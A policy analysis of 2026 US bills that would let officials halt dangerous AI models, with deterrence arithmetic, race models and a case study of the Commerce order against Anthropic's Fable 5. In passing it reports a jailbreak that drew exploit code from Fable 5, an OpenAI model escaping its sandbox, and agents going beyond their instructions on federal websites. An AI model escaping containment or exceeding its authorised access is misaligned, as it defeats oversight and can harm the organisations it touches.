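*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three texts under consideration in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

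| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it | Assessment by independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators working inside AI companies |

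SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described SAFE's halt power in November as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue halt orders almost as soon as SAFE passed, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. One of those measures would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

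None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but their talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress convenes in January.

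The politics may be shifting. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on several aspects of frontier AI safety, but none of the three December texts overrides stronger ones. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Still, a developer planning its next training run has to allow for a good chance that no halt power will exist when the run ends.

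### When the threat of a halt deters

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by scaling up fast and skipping safeguards, compared with scaling carefully, and that a halt would cost it $10 billion. These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are invented. Fast scaling pays when

gain > probability of a halt × loss from a halt

The threat therefore deters this developer only if the probability of a halt is above 20 percent (2 ÷ 10).

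Deterrence depends on how much fast scaling raises the probability of a halt. If a careful developer would face a 10 percent chance of a halt, a reckless one must face more than 30 percent for the threat to deter it. A government that halted models more or less at random would frighten developers without giving them a reason to be careful.

The loss depends on how long the halt lasts. The table applies the time limits in the July FRONTIER bill to a halted model assumed to earn $50 million a day.

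| Orders the developer expects | Length of the halt | Lost revenue | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order only | 45 days | $2.25 billion | 89% |
| Provisional and final orders | 135 days | $6.75 billion | 30% |
| The same, plus one renewal | 225 days | $11.25 billion | 18% |

A developer that expects to fix any problem within 45 days has little to fear from lost revenue alone. It might worry more about losing customers permanently and falling behind its rivals.

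**A halt that also binds rivals.** Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion loss comes from rivals getting ahead during the halt. If the government halts the whole industry, the developer loses only $4 billion, and the probability needed to deter the developer rises to 50 percent.

An industry-wide halt also gives each developer a reason to leave restraint to the others, as the threat of price controls did for drug companies. Suppose there are five developers, each would lose $4 billion in a halt, and each one that scales fast adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a halt. A developer that scales fast gains $2 billion and adds only $0.6 billion (15% × $4 billion) to its own expected loss. But if all five scale fast, the chance of a halt rises by 75 percentage points, which adds $3 billion to each developer's expected loss, more than the $2 billion it gains.

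A rule that slows every developer *beforehand* could reduce the gain from fast scaling, because much of that gain may come from beating rivals. If the gain drops to $0.5 billion, a 12.5 percent chance of a $4 billion loss is enough to deter fast scaling. SAFE's limits on capability growth might have this effect if CAISI applied them to every leading developer. A FRONTIER order, which names one developer and its models, would still make that developer lose by falling behind, but it would not slow its rivals.

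**An announced start date and grandfathering.** Suppose a halt power takes effect in 18 months and exempts models that already exist. A developer could finish its next model in time by spending an extra $1 billion. If it expects a 20 percent chance that a model finished after the start date will be halted, and a halt would cost it $10 billion, finishing early avoids an expected loss of $2 billion, so it rushes. Without the exemption, officials could still halt the finished model, and rushing would gain the developer only the revenue it earned before the start date.

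Section 8 of the July FRONTIER bill has no delayed start and doesn't exempt existing models. Developers would still have however long Congress takes to pass it. FRONTIER was introduced seven weeks after a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that interval as fast, and it covered only the start of the process.

SAFE's early halt power would discourage a developer from rushing out an obviously dangerous model. But it may not cover work that is risky without being an immediate danger, such as handing AI research over to AI systems. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research under SAFE, but probably not until the 18 months are up. A developer that expects such a ban has a reason to automate as much as it can before then, especially if the resulting models remain legal afterwards.

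**Hidden internal work.** A developer can also reduce its chance of a halt by using a model only internally. Suppose officials who learn of a dangerous model halt it half the time, and they have a 90 percent chance of learning about a released model in time but only a 20 percent chance for an internal one. The chance of a halt is then 45 percent for the released model and 10 percent for the internal one. If a halt costs the developer $10 billion, the expected cost is $4.5 billion for release and $1 billion for internal use. If internal use is worth $1.5 billion, perhaps because the model speeds up the developer's own research, the developer still builds the model but doesn't release it.

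The bills include provisions to make internal work easier to see. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the original FRONTIER bill requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verifier. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

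A verifier may be reluctant to report problems at the company that hired it, a criticism often made of auditors. The bill partly counters this by revoking a verifier's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. SAFE would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

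FRONTIER's verification requirement would not cover smaller developers, and the bill might not cover some of them at all. The July text lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

**A model too widely used to halt.** Officials also weigh the harm a model would do against the cost of halting it. Suppose they expect a model to do $20 billion of harm if it keeps running. While it is new, halting it would cost its users $5 billion, so officials would halt it. A year later, when hospitals, banks and software companies depend on it, halting it would cost $30 billion, so officials would leave it running even though it is just as dangerous. A developer that foresees this has a reason to make its model indispensable as fast as possible,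 much as a bank gains from becoming too big to fail.

FRONTIER lets officials restrict a model for particular users or purposes, or until the developer adds a specified safeguard. An order that blocked only the dangerous uses might cost the public just $3 billion, so officials would be willing to issue it. But if it also cut the developer's loss from $10 billion to $4 billion, deterrence would again require a probability of 50 percent. The milder order is more likely, but it deters better only if the added likelihood outweighs the developer's smaller loss.

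**Changing the law.** Besides racing or holding back, a developer can lobby to change the law. If a halt would cost it $10 billion, cutting the chance of one from 20 to 10 percent is worth $1 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

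### Models of a race between developers

So far the gain from fast scaling has mostly been treated as fixed, but in practice it depends on what rivals do. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this kind of race. Three of their models are useful here, though none includes a standing halt power.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

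A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, each knows only its own capability, and capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses

s = c ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × e]

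up to the maximum of 1. With a capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, a team with one rival chooses a safety level of about 0.67. With four rivals it chooses 0.33, so the chance of disaster if it wins rises from 33 to 67 percent.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, that level is only 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues find, to their surprise, that the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Laws that make developers publish what their models can do, as FRONTIER does, could therefore increase the danger, although officials need the same information to know when to step in.

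In the model, halting one developer also has a different effect from setting a minimum standard for all. If every team must meet the same safety level, all of them slow down equally and the same team wins. Suppose instead that three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, enmity is 1, and each can see the others' capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the government halts only the leader, the second team leads by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. Officials with the power to halt individual developers would therefore need to be ready to halt the runner-up too.

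That is hardest when the runner-up is abroad. The July FRONTIER bill covers developers operating in US interstate or foreign commerce, so it could reach a foreign company that sells to Americans. It would be hard to enforce against a foreign laboratory with no business or assets in the United States.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two rivals, such as two countries, in which one is ahead and each can go faster by being less careful. In this model, the laggard can have more reason to cut corners than the leader, because it will probably lose if it plays safe and so gives up less by gambling. This means a close race isn't always the most dangerous.

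A halt power could make this imbalance worse. A leading developer has a large business to lose, but a laggard with few customers might lose only $3 billion from a halt. If both stand to gain $2 billion, deterring the laggard would take a 67 percent chance of a halt, compared with 20 percent for the leader. FRONTIER requires an independent verifier only for the biggest companies, so officials may also be less likely to notice what a laggard is doing.

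Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, assume that developers copy whichever strategy has been doing well instead of calculating the best one. Safe developers take all precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and advance s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. The first to finish wins a large prize.

When the race is short and two developers compete at a time, the outcome depends on two thresholds. The developers are better off as a group if everyone is safe when

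p > 1 − 1/s

but safe behavior spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, taking risks is better for the group, and developers take them. Above 78 percent, unsafe developers fail so often that safe ones take over without regulation. Between the two thresholds, developers take risks that leave them collectively worse off, and this is where regulation helps.

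In this model, a halt can be treated as an extra setback. If unsafe developers face a 50 percent risk of failing on their own, then to raise their total risk above 78 percent, the government would have to halt more than 56 percent of those that would otherwise succeed. That threshold is much higher than the 20 percent in the earlier example, mainly because the prize for winning the race is so much larger than anything else a developer can earn.

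Han and colleagues also find that regulation can do harm by suppressing risks that were worth taking. But they judge whether a risk is worth taking by the developers' average payoff. Counting damage to the public would lower the 33 percent threshold, perhaps by a lot if the danger is a catastrophe. Their *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022) proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and punishing those that break it. FRONTIER has a partial equivalent, since large developers can face penalties for not following their own safety frameworks, but it requires them to write one.

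All three models assume that a single winner takes most of the prize. If several developers can profit side by side, each loses less by coming second, and the pressure to cut corners is weaker than in the models. No one has measured enmity or the risk of a setback in the real industry, so the models are better for working out the direction of a rule's effect than for predicting its size. There is some evidence that people in the industry see themselves in this kind of race. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

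### Whether developers would believe the threat

Creditors should believe a threat of losses under OLA if officials have a usable tool, using it costs less than a rescue, officials are willing to act, and the trigger is visible. The same conditions can be applied to the halt bills, with inaction in place of a rescue.

On paper, FRONTIER's tool is easier to use than OLA. One official can issue an order, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The government doesn't need to find a buyer or set up a bridge company, but it does need to know which models are dangerous, and that takes staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a framework proposed by OpenAI, arguing that its requirement to test models before release would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The same would be true of SAFE, which relies on government evaluators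 to test every covered model.

An order also can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are already on other people's computers. FRONTIER binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights. For such models, an order works only if officials issue it before release.

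Whether a halt does less harm than inaction depends mostly on how many people rely on the model and whether they can switch to another one. The bills are weaker here than the FDIC's plan for OLA, under which a failed bank's subsidiaries would keep serving customers. A full halt takes the product away from customers, so officials can't punish the company without also hurting them. Partial orders reduce this problem, and so does competition, because users of a halted model can move to a rival's. The threat of a halt would be most credible against one of several similar developers and least credible against the only company with a particular ability.

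Under FRONTIER, only the Secretary of Commerce has to agree to act, whereas OLA requires the agreement of the Treasury Secretary and two agencies. This removes two possible vetoes, but it also means developers have only one person to persuade. The President can dismiss the Secretary, so a developer with friends in the White House might expect to avoid a halt. The July text also makes Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so nobody else in the federal government can act on those grounds if the Secretary refuses.

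A verifier's warning would make it more awkward for the Secretary to refuse to act, since the Secretary couldn't later claim not to have known. But the Secretary doesn't have to act on the warning, and Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary's regular reports to Congress on halt orders to mention warnings that were ignored. Adding them would be an easy way to make the threat of a halt order more believable.

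FRONTIER's trigger defines fairly clearly how large a disaster must be, but much less clearly how likely or how soon. Two experts could study the same model and disagree about whether a catastrophe is "impending". The Secretary must include a technical assessment in the written finding only if the department has published methods for making one. Published methods would let developers predict what would trigger a halt, but also show them how to stay just short of it. SAFE's safety standards and growth limits could give developers clearer boundaries, but probably not for 18 months.

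Because of the word "imminent", the test may also miss a developer that scales recklessly but whose current model isn't yet dangerous. OLA has the same gap, but a bank's creditors can partly fill it by charging more as the risk builds. An AI developer would face similar pressure only if its investors, lenders or insurers expected a halt and raised their price. Much of its funding comes from shareholders, who may like the gamble if they stand to gain far more from winning the race than they could lose from a halt.

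### Where the comparison with OLA fails

Under OLA, the bank is already failing when officials have to decide. If they do nothing, it will probably go into bankruptcy and its creditors will lose money, so officials have to act to spare them. With a halt power, the developer carries on unless officials act. Hesitation or division in government therefore tends to hurt a failing bank's creditors but protect an AI developer, which makes a halt less credible than creditor losses for the same level of political will.

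Officials would also find it harder to show that a halt had been right. When a bank fails, everyone can see that it was in trouble. If a halt prevents a disaster, the only visible results are an angry company and customers without a service. If officials expect to be blamed for a halt but not credited for it, they will wait for stronger evidence than they should, and developers can plan on that delay.

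The two threats also differ in how long their effects last. OLA wipes out the shareholders and removes the managers responsible for the failure, while a FRONTIER order leaves both in place and ends when the danger does. This makes a halt easier for officials to use, since a mistake would interrupt business for weeks rather than end the company. It also lets a developer treat a halt as a delay, unless losing those weeks would make it lose the race.

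Time inconsistency can also work in the opposite direction for AI. With banks, officials may promise to be tough and then give in, but an AI developer has to worry that officials won't lift a halt order after it has fixed the problem. FRONTIER requires them to lift it and gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a request, but a frightened government might keep finding new reasons to renew the order. Developers need to believe that officials will lift a halt as well as impose one, because if they expect to stay halted whatever they do, they have less reason to invest in fixing problems and more reason to hide them.

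## What AI developers did under an actual halt and the threat of more in 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two newest models, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to shut both down worldwide. Commerce lifted the order on June 30. Because Commerce had improvised the order using export-control law, the episode is better evidence of how a developer reacts to a halt than of how developers behave under a standing threat of one. Developers' actions over the next five months are more relevant to the threat, but AI agents' break-ins to other organizations' systems, continued competition among developers, and the approaching midterm elections may also have influenced those actions.

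### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model this capable and gave only a handful of organizations access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

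The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

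Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

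Anthropic has an interest in calling the danger small. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global reported. He said such assessments are made at CAISI, the department's AI testing center. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

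The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

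The law firm Mayer Brown sees several problems with the order. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce that authority, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce didn't already have it. And the order covered every foreigner, though the rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

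Talks in mid-June ended without a deal, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 therefore came back before the other restricted model even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users by name. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

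According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The article cites a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

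In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) quickly and to set aside computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. So the halt made the company more cautious, but if weaker models really could do the same things, the public gained little safety from it.

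### What other developers could learn from it

Developers had little reason to expect this order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the executive order expressly created no licensing requirement. Developers' behavior before June 12 is therefore almost no evidence of how they would respond to a known halt power.

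After June 12, AI developers had good reason to expect that another halt was possible. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That amounts to an informal standby power with no published trigger or time limit. Kessler also said that letters like the one to Anthropic don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so Commerce can act quickly.

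The June order gives other developers little reason to think that being careful will protect them from a halt. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Commerce still halted the model. Suppose a rival concludes that a careful release has a 20 percent chance of provoking an order and a careless one 25 percent. If an order would cost it $1 billion, being careful saves it an expected $50 million, which may be less than the safeguards cost.

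A rival might also conclude that politics mattered more than safety. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and that the administration wanted to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center is a persistent critic of the administration, and it concedes that the order may have been legitimate. But a developer that suspects retaliation has more reason to seek political allies in Washington than to improve its safeguards.

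The halt also lasted only 18 days. At the $50 million a day assumed earlier, that would cost $900 million, less than half of the $2 billion that the hypothetical developer gained by scaling recklessly. Even if it were certain to face such a halt, the developer wouldn't be deterred. The threat would be stronger if customers left permanently. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and took it as proof that the European Union needed AI of its own.

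The episode should at least ease the fear that a halt would never end, because Anthropic fixed the problem officials had raised and got its models back within three weeks.

### More staged releases

OpenAI was the next to change its plans. On June 26 it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day but held back at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch around July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

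This is the clearest case of the order influencing another company. OpenAI didn't have to guess what officials wanted, because they asked it directly, but the request must have been harder to refuse two weeks after the shutdown of Fable 5. The Center says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI described the preview as part of its ongoing work with the government, and it might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

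Staged release and early government testing both predate the order, though it probably strengthened them. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model in April. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, extending a scheme that already included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

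Anthropic's next release fits the same pattern. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic had divided its models this way on June 9, before it received any order.

### A review system that only the companies can see

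The executive order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary review. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4 the White House showed the framework to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Conner writes that it is also an open question which models the framework covers.

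Even companies that have read the framework may not know the threshold for review. Gao (2026) explains in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that officials decide whether to review a model using a classified test of its hacking and cyberdefense abilities. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't train a model to stay just under it, but also can't tell which risks to avoid, so the threat mostly encourages it to keep talking to officials.

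That may be enough to make a voluntary system compulsory in practice. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, points out that a company must take part to learn whether the framework covers its model. The government also helps choose which partners get a model early, which gives companies another reason to cooperate. The newsletter quotes the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying that developers would probably join "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Drug companies had a similar motive for holding down prices in 1993.

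The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The exemption is awkward because officials can't halt these models after release. A developer could escape review by publishing its model's weights, but few leading developers are likely to do so for that reason alone, since they earn much of their money by selling access to models that customers can't download.

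### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also slowed its own training, first halting development in July after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

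A further pause came in late September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

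Three days later OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

Fear of a federal halt is unlikely to be the main reason for these pauses, although they look like the restraint that a halt power is supposed to produce. President Trump said that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and on September 29 he promised never to stifle the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If OpenAI had been responding mainly to the government, these assurances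 should have made it feel freer to continue. The security incidents explain the timing much better.

The incidents may have affected developers partly through political pressure, however. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, the FRONTIER Act and other bills were before Congress, and OpenAI announced the Astra delay the day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House. A company in that position might hold back partly to make a new law seem unnecessary. The public record isn't enough to distinguish this motive from sincere worry about safety, and OpenAI may well have had both.

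### The September accord

The White House meeting on September 29 produced a voluntary agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire independent outside auditors to check those controls, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. The agreement says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

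Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Scribner, Mills and Curi found its scope and enforcement unclear (*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had previously committed to it. The accord is therefore weak evidence that any company changed its behavior.

The accord resembles the drug industry's attempt to jointly restrain prices. But it sets no penalty, so a company that quietly skimped on its controls would lose little unless an auditor or a rival exposed it.

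The companies also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to a halt. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump said the executives had also agreed to spend more on local schools or energy costs near their data centers, which were meeting opposition from both parties. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, also sees a commercial motive, arguing that the largest developers gain by helping to write the safety rules because they can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller competitors.

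### Possible signs of racing

Two releases in June might look like attempts to beat a deadline. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the executive order, and OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 less than four weeks after the order, both well before the government's review framework was due. Anthropic also knew a policy was coming, because it had worked with officials for weeks as they developed it.

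But the framework was voluntary, so acting before it took effect gained them little. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch and had moved extra staff onto them a month earlier, which doesn't look like a rushed release. Ordinary competition could easily explain both dates. OpenAI's later pauses are weak evidence against racing. It stopped training while Congress was still considering halt bills, but those bills were unlikely to pass soon, and developers would have gained little by racing under the July FRONTIER bill.

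The European Union's AI Act gave developers a clearer deadline for releasing models. Its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and Article 111 gives developers of models already on the market by then until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late to qualify for the extra time. If the extra time had mattered much to OpenAI, it would presumably have tried to launch a week earlier. But missing the deadline was a much smaller setback than a halt would be, because the extra time only postponed duties such as documentation and risk assessment. Developers might still rush to release models before a deadline with greater consequences.

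### Keeping models inside the company

A halt power could also encourage developers to keep their most powerful models for internal use. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest of these safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

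The employees cite danger as their reason, not the risk of an order. In internal tests, the models had been hard to contain or control. Some staff wanted training to stop altogether, which would not help hide work from the government. OpenAI's September pause also covered the training and testing of its most capable models, so the company wasn't simply moving risky work out of sight.

Whatever the motive, keeping more models in-house would make a halt power harder to use, because the voluntary federal review is designed around public release. The June order did apply within Anthropic, barring the company's own foreign employees from both models. But Commerce acted on a flaw that researchers at another company had found in a public product, and nobody outside Anthropic could have found it in a model that only Anthropic used.

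### Why share prices are a poor guide

Economists learned about OLA mostly from the prices of bank bonds. Market prices are much less useful for studying AI developers. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June. Amazon and Google own stakes in it, but they earn most of their money elsewhere, and Amazon's researchers had set off the dispute. Commerce also sent its letter after US stock markets had closed for the weekend, so Monday's prices would also reflect two more days of unrelated news.

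The effect of the FRONTIER Act's introduction on July 23 would be even harder to detect. If a halt power would reduce a company's value by 5 percent, and the bill's introduction raised the chance of such a law by 2 percentage points, the share price should fall by 0.1 percent, much less than it moves on an ordinary day. Developers' borrowing terms would be a closer parallel to the evidence on banks, especially if a lender asked for more interest or added a clause about government orders.

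### Calls for fixed rules

The June order made developers and lawmakers more interested in written rules. Anthropic complied with it but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had supported a blocking power before June, so the order wasn't the cause of that support. Altman said the process behind the GPT-5.6 delay wasn't quite optimal. Gregory Meeks of the House committee complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the standards it used to evaluate models.

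Legal commentators mostly agreed. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI in charge of evaluation, whereas the executive order relies on intelligence and cyberdefense agencies.

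The companies wanted different rules, though. Gao summarizes their positions in August:

| Company | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A single federal standard that replaces state laws |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, without overriding state laws unless the federal law is as strong |
| Google | An independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary safety audits |
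| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | No early restrictions on open-weight models |

Each position suits the company's business to some extent. For example, the last three companies benefit from the spread of open models, and OpenAI would rather follow one law than fifty. A company's stated position can also differ from what it lobbies for, as critics of the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October pointed out.

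Anthropic is also trying to make it easier to predict what would trigger a future order. It is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic would therefore benefit if officials adopted the scale, but other developers would also learn more from it than from a classified test.

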